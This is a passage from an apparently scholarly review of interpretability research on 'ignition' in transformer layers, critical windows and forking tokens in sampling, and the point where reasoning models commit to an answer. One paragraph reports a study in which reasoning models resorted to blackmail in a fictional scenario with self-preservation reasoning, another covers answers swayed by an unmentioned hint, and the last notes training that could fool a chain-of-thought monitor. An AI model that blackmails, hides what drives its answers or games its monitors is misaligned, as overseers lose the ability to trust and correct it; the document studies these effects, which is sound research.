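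These results pass the steepness and two-peak tests on the activations themselves. But they are closer to one finding than two, because sharp switches and a little variation between sentences are enough to produce two peaks. Suppose the switching points for one pair range from 0.4 to 0.6 across sentences. If each switch takes only 0.05 of α, most trials at α = 0.5 will already be near one end or the other. If each response is proportional, the same trials will lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In the human experiments, the variation was instead between repeated trials of one stimulus.

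The mixtures also differ from ordinary ambiguity, in which a word such as "bank" has two meanings but an input vector the model saw in training. A vector halfway between two countries corresponds to no token, so later layers might be moving an unnatural activation towards a natural one, as in the work on stable regions and basins. The experiment also recorded only activations, so it doesn't show whether the model went on to write about the country its activations settled on.

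### Does the switch need a workspace?

The critical essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* argues that "ignition" is just the point at which the model commits to an interpretation, and that an experiment with ambiguous inputs is bound to find such a point.

The first half of this argument is fair, but the second overstates the case, because a network doesn't have to resolve a mixture internally. It could carry both countries to the last layer and give them equal probability, as a linear network would. This model settles on one country well before the output, across most of the activation, and that is a real finding about its layers.

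The finding is weaker evidence for the workspace, though. The sharpening begins around layer 21, long before the lens produces coherent output, and most of the layers over which it happens come before layer 38. It also affects the part of the activation outside the J-space. If entry into the workspace caused the switch, we would expect that part to stay graded for longer than it does. The finding fits equally well with early layers resolving the ambiguity and passing a nearly settled result to the J-space. The J-space part is slightly sharper, which counts slightly against this reading, but the extraction methods differ. The J-space part is a projection onto two directions chosen for those specific countries, and the other part is everything left over.

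The workspace boundary is also open to dispute. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of its upper end "somewhat post-hoc". They divide the network into early, workspace and output layers partly because J-lens vectors form three blocks when compared across depth. But they say that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some layers makes them look sharper than they are. The essay cites an early outside analysis of open models that found no sharp three-block pattern. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the J-space picks out something significant whether or not it resembles a global workspace, but that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact.

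An independent reproduction, *JLence*, applied the method to Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. The lens again found unspoken intermediate steps, and the rate at which its top word matched the model's own prediction showed a three-zone profile. *JLence* did not reproduce the J-space's special role in reasoning. In Gemma-2-9b, removing J-space directions lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for random directions. This only weakly contradicts the original finding, because *JLence* used a simpler removal method and its models are probably much smaller than Claude.

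*JLence* did not include the mixed-embedding experiment, so the evidence for the switch comes from one group with access to Claude's activations. The result would be easy to check elsewhere, because anyone can insert a mixed vector into an open model and the projection share does not require the J-lens.

### The experiment that Dehaene and Naccache asked for

Outside criticism contributed to the ambiguity results. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing. They objected that the early draft showed a workspace of limited capacity but not how content entered it. In their theory, entry is nonlinear, competitive and all-or-none. A content should be either present or absent, though it may vary in intensity once it has entered.

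One proposed experiment presents a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at varying contrast. J-space activity should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. When the stimulus is held exactly at the threshold, outcomes should split into two groups across runs. Another proposed experiment would test competition by having the model hold two things in mind at once.

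In the final version of their commentary, they say the added analyses show that later layers turn an ambiguous input into an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They also note that performance drops moderately when the model has to maintain a representation of a concept while doing arithmetic. They conclude that the system has a limited capacity, though perhaps not the same limits as a human's. The heading above this passage still reads "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated".

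That caution is justified because the country experiment mixes two countries instead of presenting one faintly. In the masked-digit experiment, a volunteer could report seeing nothing when the stimulus was weak. The country experiment has no such outcome, because changing α weakens one country while strengthening the other, and from layer 38 on at least one of them ranks highly in the J-lens even for the most ambiguous mixtures. It therefore tests selection between two contents, whereas ignition primarily concerns whether a content enters the workspace at all.

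The missing experiment would gradually shift one country's input vector towards a neutral one, such as the average over many nouns, and record when the country's J-lens vector becomes active. If the theory applies to transformers, many inputs near the threshold should produce either a full response or almost none. Adding small random noise to the input could create the run-to-run variation that a transformer lacks.

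### Amplification and displacement

Ignition in the brain also amplifies itself, and the paper has some evidence on amplification. Gurnee and colleagues fed a J-lens vector at one layer, by itself, into the next feed-forward block and divided the length of the output by the typical length for random directions. This ratio, which they called the gain, was close to 1 before the workspace, rose to about 10 within it, and fell again in the final layers. For the output directions of single feed-forward units, the gain stayed near 1 at every depth.

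They describe the gain as a first-pass approximation, because a real activation contains much else that could change how the block responds. Two further reasons count against treating the gain as self-amplification. First, it measures the output's length but not its direction, so a block that receives "France" and writes "Paris", "Europe" and "euro" would have a high gain without strengthening "France". Second, the switch sharpens mostly between layers 21 and 42, where the gain is still near 1 or only beginning to rise, so a gain of 10 deeper in the network cannot explain the sharpening. Early layers might amplify directions that the J-lens misses, but nobody has measured that.

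The gain does support broadcasting, meaning that many parts of the network respond to J-space content. The paper's attention results support it too. For each head, the researchers tested whether the output for a J-lens vector points more towards that vector than towards other J-lens vectors. A small set of heads passes these vectors on strongly and faithfully. Disabling the top 1% of heads cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. These heads copy content to later positions, which helps it spread and last but does not amplify it.

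The paper also examines competition, another part of ignition. The model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted a word as present if it reached the lens's top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, with one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all of them were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. For a list of animals, the J-space seems to hold the category "animal", which appears through the lens as many animal names.

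When the list changed category, the old content disappeared quickly. After eight animal words, one colour word was enough for colour words to dominate the readings. In lists with four blocks of 20 words, each category lasted through its own block and vanished within the first few words of the next. The change of topic therefore clears the old words, because the passage of tokens alone did not.

The abrupt change of topic reflects what the model selects at each position. The experiment does not show two active contents suppressing each other, because a transformer has no single shared space in which one could push out the other. The layers build a separate residual stream at each comma, and attention can still retrieve the animal representations from earlier commas. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that this access to the past may let a model's workspace change more abruptly from token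 to token than a person's does from moment to moment.

The dual-task experiment comes closer, because both contents compete at the same position. The model had to think about two things while copying a sentence. Two simple concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, interfered little with each other. Where one appeared in the lens's top ten, the other did too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that combined separate prompts. A concept and an arithmetic problem shared a position only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The answer to the problem reached the top five somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the model did only the arithmetic, and in 72% when it also had to think about a concept.

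There is some competition, but it depends on the task. Two held concepts hardly interfere, while a calculation and a concept mostly alternate. A strict bottleneck that admits one content at a time would have affected both cases. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether this competition resembles the sharp competition seen in the brain, and that they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

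### Why recurrence matters

The loops that Dehaene and Naccache find missing in a transformer explain the threshold, amplification and persistence together, because a signal passes through the same connections repeatedly. A signal above the threshold can drive its own growth until it reaches a ceiling, and can then outlast the stimulus. A signal below the threshold shrinks with each pass and dies out.

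In a transformer, a difference can persist without growing, because the residual stream carries it forward from layer to layer. For the difference to grow with depth, successive layers would each have to learn to enlarge it, since each has its own weights.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest two partial substitutes for recurrence, depth and the written text, which have different limits. A recurrent network that runs for twenty steps does the same computation as twenty stacked layers with identical weights, so a deep transformer could imitate it for that many steps. Gurnee and colleagues add that stacked layers can do strictly more, because they need not be identical. The loop through the text can run for as long as the model keeps writing, but it passes on only one token at a time.

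The narrowing widths suggest that successive layers help amplify small differences between inputs. For example, if the switching point for a sentence is 0.5, inputs with α at 0.45 and 0.55 have projection shares that differ by about 0.1 in an early layer and by close to 1 after the switch has sharpened. Relative to the distance between the two unmixed cases, the gap has grown about tenfold. This amplification is also consistent with the later levelling-off, since a share already near 0 or 1 can't move much closer to that limit.

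This is amplification, but it has not been shown to be self-amplification. Each layer might be responding to the country representation that earlier layers have strengthened, as in a loop, or separately to the original mixture, which the residual stream still carries. Changing the activation slightly at layer 25 while holding the input fixed would distinguish these explanations. The growth depends on the activation itself if later layers enlarge the change, and on the input if they cancel it and restore the original choice.

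### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to reduce ignition to a single number that could be compared across models. The study covers twelve models: nine ordinary transformers, two Mamba models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention, and Huginn-3.5B, which passes its activations through the same block repeatedly. Rahbar trained probes at every layer to read grammatical and other linguistic properties, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy:

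accuracy(l) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−β(l − l₀))),

where l is the layer, l₀ the midpoint of the rise and β its steepness. The fitted β is the Ignition Index.

The horizontal axis of this curve is depth, whereas ignition is a threshold in stimulus strength. Rahbar argues that the two are analogous because the formulas have the same form. But if one layer computes whether a noun is plural, and the strength of its output is proportional to the clarity of the input, probe accuracy could jump at that layer and give a very high index even though the response has no threshold. Rahbar did vary the input by masking between none and all of the content words, but fitted a separate curve over depth for each of the six masking levels. Fitting accuracy at each layer against the amount of masking would come much closer to testing for ignition.

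The fits are also unstable. When accuracy jumps between one layer and the next, any sufficiently large β fits equally well, so Rahbar capped it at 300. Of the 504 fits, 116 (23%) hit this cap, mostly when 80% or more of the content words were masked and probe accuracy was near chance. On a determiner-noun agreement test, several models had their highest index with 60% or more of the content words masked, when the input contained less information that could trigger ignition.

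The transition widths raise a different problem. By Rahbar's formula, the distance between 10% and 90% of the rise is 4.39/β. The widths in the results are very different:

| Model | Layers | Index | Width from formula | Width reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 204.0 | 0.022 | 3.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 175.7 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 173.1 | 0.025 | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 135.3 | 0.032 | 31.4 |
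| Huginn-3.5B, over depth | up to 64 | 111.0 | 0.040 | 85.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 60.5 | 0.073 | 8.7 |

A change of units cannot reconcile the last two columns, because the two middle-sized Pythia models have almost the same index and the same number of layers, but their reported widths differ more than sixfold. Pythia 70M's reported width also exceeds its number of layers. The discrepancy might come partly from averaging the widths of individual fits instead of computing one width from the average index, since a few shallow curves would dominate such an average. The formula's values are also hard to interpret. If β is measured per layer, as its definition implies, they are small fractions of a layer, and probes at whole layers cannot distinguish them.

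Rahbar's main result is that transformers have an average index of 130.0 and Mamba models 68.7, a gap of 89%. These averages do not match the scores for individual models. The two Mamba models score 111.5 and 78.9, both above their reported average. If the individual scores are correct, their unweighted averages are 149.2 for transformers and 95.2 for Mamba, a gap of 57%. The difference may still be real, but its size is uncertain, and a steeper rise over depth in transformers would not show that attention produces ignition.

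A control with shuffled labels gave an average index of 11.8, versus 113.1 with the real ones. This shows that the curves depend on real linguistic information, though the same would be true of any task the probes can learn. Rahbar reports that three of the four hypotheses set down in advance were not confirmed. The index did not rise steadily with model size or input clarity. During training, it jumped much earlier than predicted in one Pythia model and showed no clear jump in another.

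Rahbar's remaining hypothesis was that Huginn would have the highest index because its repeated block resembles the loops in the brain. Measured over depth, Huginn scored 111.0, below the transformer average. Rahbar then fitted the curve over the block's repetitions, obtained 234.8, and concluded that recurrence strengthens ignition when ignition is measured along the right axis.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two measurements share most of their data. According to the appendix, the depth curve counts each repetition as a layer and adds only the few layers before and after the block. A doubling of the index may therefore reflect the curve fitting more than the model. In the task with the largest difference, the index rose from 44.9 to 299.9, close to the cap of 300. Huginn was also the only model without a completed shuffled-label control.

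Huginn would still be a good model in which to test for self-amplification, because its repeated block uses the same weights on every pass. A researcher could start two runs from slightly different activations and measure the distance between them after each pass. If a small difference grows by a similar factor each time and then levels off, the block is amplifying its own output, as a loop in the brain would. Probe accuracy cannot reveal this, because it would also rise if each pass only added a little more evidence.

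## Probability theory and resampling: why an outcome can be fixed within a few tokens

The country experiment followed a single token position through the layers. An outcome can also become fixed from one token to the next, and a random draw can decide which outcome it is. Because each sampled token becomes part of the input, two runs from the same prompt can diverge at one word and end with different answers. Probability theory explains why this can take only a few tokens, and researchers measure how many it takes by restarting a model many times from different points in a finished text.

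### How fast the odds can move

Suppose a model's possible responses to a prompt fall into two equally likely groups, A and B, such as stories about a cat and stories about a dog. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of A by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(token | A) / P(token | B).

If A and B start out equally likely and the next token is 100 times more likely under A than under B, the odds become 100:1 in one step, which gives A a probability of 99%. If each token is only 1.1 times more likely under A, reaching the same odds takes ln 100 / ln 1.1, or about 48 tokens. The log-odds rise by 4.6 in both cases, either all at once or by 0.095 per token.

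The figure of 48 assumes that every token favours A, but when the evidence is weak, some tokens in real text favour B. If each token favours one group or the other by a factor of 1.1, about 52.4% of the tokens in a text from group A favour A, and the odds take roughly 1,000 tokens on average to reach 100:1. An outcome therefore becomes fixed more abruptly when the two groups differ sharply at one place than when they differ slightly everywhere.

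### The theory of critical windows

A critical window is a short stretch of generation that settles a feature of the final output. The idea comes from diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step and often settle its subject or background within a narrow range of steps. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proved bounds on these windows for diffusion models. The proof required the data to be a mixture of distributions with a single peak each, and the error bound grew with the number of dimensions. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removed both limitations and extended the theory to language models.

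Their theory covers any *localisation sampler*, which generates an output by reversing a step-by-step degradation process. In that process, each version of the output depends only on the one before and contains less information about the original. The sampler works backwards, drawing a slightly less degraded version at each step. Degrading means adding noise in a diffusion model and deleting the last token in a language model, so reversing one step in a language model is ordinary next-token prediction.

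Imagine deleting the end of a story about a brown cat and letting the same model finish it. After a few deletions the story is still about a brown cat. After more, the word "brown" is gone but "cat" remains, and the new ending may involve a cat of any colour. After still more, the story may be about a dog. The theorem gives conditions for the middle case. It measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event. For some small number ε, it requires that after the deletions:

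- the remaining openings of brown-cat stories and of all cat stories differ by at most ε;
- the remaining openings of cat stories and of all other stories differ by at least 1 − ε².

The regenerated stories then differ from a random sample of cat stories by at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2),

where W is the probability of the other stories divided by that of cat stories. If the two are equally likely and ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.085. The first term covers whatever trace of "brown" is left, since continuing two nearly identical sets of openings cannot make them more different. The second covers the risk that the model continues a cat story as something else. The critical window for "brown" lies between the most deletions that still preserve the colour and the fewest that erase it.

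The theorem assumes very little about the texts and nothing about the network. It would hold for a lookup table with the same probabilities, so a narrow critical window is not evidence of a threshold in the activations. The theorem also does not guarantee that a window is narrow, or that any number of deletions meets both conditions.

The window's width depends on how quickly the groups separate, and Li and colleagues work out two cases that parallel the odds example. In the first, safe replies open with a refusal and harmful ones do not, so the window lasts only the few tokens it takes for the openings to become distinct. In the second, they model solving a problem as a random walk that steps towards the right answer with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak one. The window's width is then proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ makes the window four times as wide.

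The sharpness of the transition also depends on how the sampler generates text, even when the data are the same. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares models that generate many tokens in parallel by undoing some form of corruption. For an artificial set of random binary strings of length d, the critical window takes up about 1/d of the process when the corruption hides tokens, but about 1/√d when it replaces them at random or adds Gaussian noise.

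### Critical windows in real answers

Li and colleagues looked for critical windows in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 400 questions from each of seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. They cut each answer at several fractions of its length, resampled the rest 100 times, and recorded how often the original answer recurred. They counted a critical window wherever this share rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On the MATH benchmark, windows appeared in 42.2% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5.

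Answers with windows were less accurate in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 3 and 73 percentage points. Some of this gap follows from the definition, because the share can rise by more than 50 points only if fewer than half of the restarts gave the original answer beforehand. Questions that the model answers the same way every time therefore can't have a window, and these are probably the easier ones. The neighbouring cuts may be many tokens apart, so these results don't show that a single token was responsible.

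### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 token by token. At each position, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical model to search for positions where the distribution of answers changed suddenly.

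In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until token 34, where the original text named Mia Sara. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Other forks were harder to anticipate, such as one in a mathematics problem where the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

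The share of answers with at least one sudden change ranged from 0% for a coin-flip puzzle to 63% for a task of joining the last letters of names, and was 43% for general-knowledge questions. The paper suggests that language models may effectively decide on an outcome as they sample each token, instead of planning it in advance.

Some of the apparent instability was noise. If the true probability of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The formulas in the 2024 paper also weight each continuation by its probability, even though more likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. As a result, a few continuations can dominate the estimate.

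Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. They sampled 200 continuations per alternative token, and 1,000 for two questions, generating 1.77 billion tokens in total. Most of the jitter disappeared. The spread of answers was flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with abrupt changes at a few forks. The remaining error shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected from pure sampling noise. This evidence, which covers only short answers from small models, supports the existence of forks but not the earlier impression that the outcome is unstable throughout.

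### Influential sentences

A long chain of thought has too many tokens to restart from each one, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, restarted from each sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences, and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. They defined a sentence's importance as

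D_KL[ p(answer | a different sentence in its place) ‖ p(answer | the sentence) ],

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A replacement counted only if its meaning was different enough, because a paraphrase would reveal little.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the most influence, while those that carried out calculations had little. In a post about the work, Bogdan and Macar give the example of finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20 but overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead. Most alternatives to that sentence led to a wrong answer, and the later calculations largely followed from it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a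 related idea, the commitment boundary, which is the point in a chain of thought after which further steps seem to have no causal influence on the final answer.

Removing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can state the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed absent. They applied this to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect, so a monitor that checked only for stated motives would have focused on the less influential sentences.

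The same study found a case with no decisive sentence. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 reasoning texts that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer parts of each text into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each prompt. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole text, which corresponds to the hypothetical case of many tokens that each have a ratio of 1.1. The plotted curves for single texts also rise gradually, so averaging across questions did not create the effect, and a search for a single moment of decision would miss it.

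### Choice by sampling and choice by computation

Before a model samples its next token, the probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities after each possible token, weighted by how likely each token is. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one leads to "Yes" 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Before sampling, "Yes" has a probability of 50%. The activations may encode those odds, but they cannot show which answer this run will give, because the random number that selects the token has not been generated yet.

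If a model reliably works out 17 × 23 over its next ten sentences, by contrast, nearly every restart ends at 391, even from the first sentence, so the resampling curve stays near 100% throughout. This is why calculation sentences can be essential and still have low importance in the resampling studies. A sudden change in the curve marks a token or sentence that could have come out differently.

To test whether an outcome is already fixed or still depends on sampling, a researcher keeps the text up to some point and restarts from there many times with random sampling. If the answers split, the outcome is still open. If nearly all agree, the outcome already follows from the model's state, as it would if the model had formed a plan before writing, and a monitor can look for signs of it there. Repeating the restarts after each likely next token shows whether that token determines the outcome.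 Bogdan and colleagues treated an answer as settled once more than 98% of restarts agreed. Even 100 identical answers out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 97%, so the test can miss a rare alternative.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates sampling with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", and later asks for the number. Suppose the program picks the most likely token at every step until the final reply, and samples only that reply. Every run then has the same internal state before the answer. If one run gives 7 and another gives 3, neither number was secretly chosen earlier. The model may still favor 7 in general, in which case 7 would appear more often across runs. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to name the mistake of treating a later report as proof of an earlier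 choice.

Activations can nevertheless contain information about an outcome that is not yet fixed. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the spread of final answers in ten examples from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes' error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.11 with the model's own activations and 0.19 with activations from a Gemma model reading the same text. This suggests that the model's activations contain some information about the odds beyond what the words convey. But the prediction task was easy, because the test positions came from the same texts as the training positions and the odds change little between forks.

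Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards a particular answer. In their main example, steering worked fairly well until the word "loss" at token 114, where the outcome became nearly fixed. Its success then dropped almost to zero. This is consistent with the model committing to an answer at that token, but the drop could also occur if steering still shifted the log-odds by as much as before. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises a probability of 1% to only 7%.

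David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that after only a few reasoning tokens, probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct. This does not mean the model had already committed to an answer, because a probe could make the same prediction by recognising a hard question.

Restarts must also sample tokens at random for their agreement to be evidence of early commitment. If a program always picks the most likely token, restarting from any point on its own path reproduces the same ending, so agreement is automatic, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. They instead computed, at each token, the log-odds between two possible verdicts if the model were to write one at that moment. In simple arithmetic tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model came to favour its eventual verdict steadily,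 with a probability of at least 88%, an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable. This held for wrong verdicts too.

Their measurement and resampling can disagree and both be correct. Early in a reliable calculation, restarts may all reach the same answer even though the model would still be guessing if made to answer immediately. Resampling shows that the outcome is determined, but finding out when the model has worked out the answer requires interrupting its reasoning.

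## Truncation experiments: when reasoning settles on an answer

A truncation experiment stops a model's reasoning partway and makes the model answer immediately, which shows what answer it gives based on the reasoning so far. Researchers repeat this after every sentence and plot the answer's probability. They usually interpret a sharp rise as the point where the model settled on its answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

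In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues split a finished chain of thought into n sentences and build n + 1 inputs:

Xᵢ = question + first i sentences + end-of-reasoning marker + "Therefore, the final answer is".

The inputs range from X₀, which contains no reasoning, to Xₙ, which contains all of it. For each input, the researchers record the model's answer and a probability pᵢ that measures its confidence. They compare each answer with the model's final answer, so the method can track how a wrong answer forms as well as a right one.

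*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can answer correctly at a given cut from whether its answer stays correct at every later cut. Only the second is about commitment, because a model can answer correctly at an early cut and incorrectly at a later one. The study also discards responses that resume the calculation instead of answering, because the model could otherwise fill in the missing steps after the cut.

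The added phrase is itself an intervention because, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, it pushes the model to answer when it might have kept reasoning.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues tested three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and Gemma-4-26B from Google. The questions came from two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). To compare traces, meaning individual chains of thought, they rescaled the confidence in each one:

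p̃ᵢ = (pᵢ − p₀) / (pₙ − p₀).

This is 0 without reasoning and 1 with all of it. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, most values were close to 0 or 1. The largest increase from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest (the median of 3,119 traces, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 4.9). They call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary:

i* = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is greatest.

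The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In every analysed trace, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between p₀ and pₙ.

Before the boundary, the models sometimes gave a different answer with confidence above that halfway point. In gpt-oss-20b, traces with such a "mid-guess" averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. When the model solved the same problem several times, most of the mid-guesses recurred.

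### What the largest jump can show

The boundary is defined as the largest jump, so every trace has one, even if its confidence climbs steadily with small random wobbles. The evidence for an abrupt change is therefore the two peaks and the ratio of 4.6, both of which Scalena and colleagues report only for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500.

The two peaks are weak evidence because the analysis partly produces them. Rescaling fixes the ends of every curve at 0 and 1, and even a steady rise in log-odds from −6 to 6 would put about 63% of the probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

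The ratio is better evidence, because an even rise in log-odds gives several similar increases around the midpoint unless each step is very large. For the largest increase to be 4.6 times the second largest, every sentence would have to add about 3.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 30. That isn't plausible over twenty or more sentences, so a few sentences probably contribute much of the evidence in a typical trace. The 4.6 figure is a median, so half of the traces have a lower ratio.

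The selection of traces also favours a jump. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model already answered correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised the correct answer's probability by less than 0.5. This makes sense for studying reasoning that matters, but it guarantees a rise of at least 0.5 in every remaining trace. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report, based on linear probes of the last token before the reasoning starts, that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. Such a trace may have no boundary within the text.

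*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* also defines pᵢ inconsistently. The main text describes it as the highest probability of any answer, but an appendix treats it as the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the first definition, the largest jump could occur when the model becomes confident in a wrong answer, and a later switch to the right answer might produce no jump. The second definition avoids this problem but does not distinguish between answers that start with the same token, such as 49 and 420. The researchers excluded these collisions, which affected about 9% of cases on average but 57% for Gemma on AIME 2025.

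Even a real jump may mark the end of a calculation instead of a choice between answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, where Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum value of an expression. They tracked the correct answer's probability with the logit lens instead of forcing answers. The probability was 0.00 at the sentence that derived a lower bound of 16, and 1.00 at the next sentence, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The jump came when the model stated the result, although the inference was already in the previous sentence.

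Some mid-guesses are probably unfinished calculations as well. In one of Gemma's AIME problems, the forced final answer took the form 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, and 21, a term in that sum, had appeared earlier as a guess. A repeated attempt would produce 21 again, which may partly explain why mid-guesses recur.

Resampling from just before the boundary could separate the two cases. If the runs reach the same answer, the sentence only completed a calculation, but if their answers differ, it helped settle the answer, as in a critical window. Scalena and colleagues did not make this comparison.

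A jump between two sentences also does not pass the steepness test, which requires a small change in the input. Adding a sentence such as "so the total is 70" is a large change, and a model with no internal threshold could respond to it just as sharply. Experimenters would have to change the input gradually, for example by weakening the evidence in that sentence a little at a time.

### Corrupting the numbers

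Scalena and colleagues tested whether text before the boundary matters more than text after it by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025. They added a random nonzero integer from −5 to 5 to a fixed share of the numbers, then forced the model to answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
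|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the two conditions are not matched. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model could not use later text to recover. When they altered the later numbers, they kept the whole trace, including the intact derivation. A fairer comparison would alter the earlier numbers and leave the later text in place.

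Scalena and colleagues show that the model can produce its answer without the reasoning after the boundary. That reasoning can still change the answer, as it did in 28% of cases when half of its numbers were wrong, so their term for it, "epiphenomenal", is too strong if it means having little or no influence on the answer. They also note that the later reasoning might have uses that do not show up in forced answers, such as helping with follow-up questions.

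### Finding the boundary in a single pass

Truncation can locate the boundary only after the trace is complete, and it needs a separate forced answer for every sentence. A monitor would have to recognise the boundary as the model writes. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe for each model on the activations at the ends of sentences. The probe labels each sentence as no guess, mid-guess or final guess, and signals commitment after two final-guess labels in a row.

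They trained the probes on part of MATH-500 and tested them on the rest and on the other three question sets, for which the table gives the lowest and highest results:

| Model | Questions | Detected | Too early | Missed | Exact | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other sets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 3–23% |
| Gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
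| Gemma-4-26B | Other sets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other sets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% |

The unit of the delay is unclear. The results are given as percentages, but the unit is steps in the caption and a fraction of the trace in the main text. A fraction is more likely. A delay of nine steps would be hard to reconcile with a related test on gpt-oss-20b, where one final-guess label was enough and the probe's median error was a single sentence.

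The detection rates overstate how precisely the probes locate the boundary. The caption defines a detection as a signal within two steps of the boundary, but the detected, early and missed shares in the appendix add up to about 100%, so "detected" seems to include any signal at or after the boundary, however late. The probes rarely miss that an answer has formed, but they seldom identify the sentence where it formed. Gemma's error rate on MATH-500 is also uncertain, because the appendix lists 95% detected and none missed for the chosen probe.

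The probes detect more than the average timing across traces. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first final-guess label kept 89% of its full accuracy and saved 39% of its reasoning tokens. Waiting for five labels in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. Stopping every trace at the same fraction of its length gave lower accuracy for the same saving. The largest loss was on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%.

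*Drop the Act* uses a similar probe in training. Its method, ProFIL, filters reinforcement learning samples based on whether the probe detects reasoning written after the model has committed to an answer. After this training, a monitor would need an independent check, because the training might lower the probe's score without changing when the model settles on an answer.

### Defining commitment by stability

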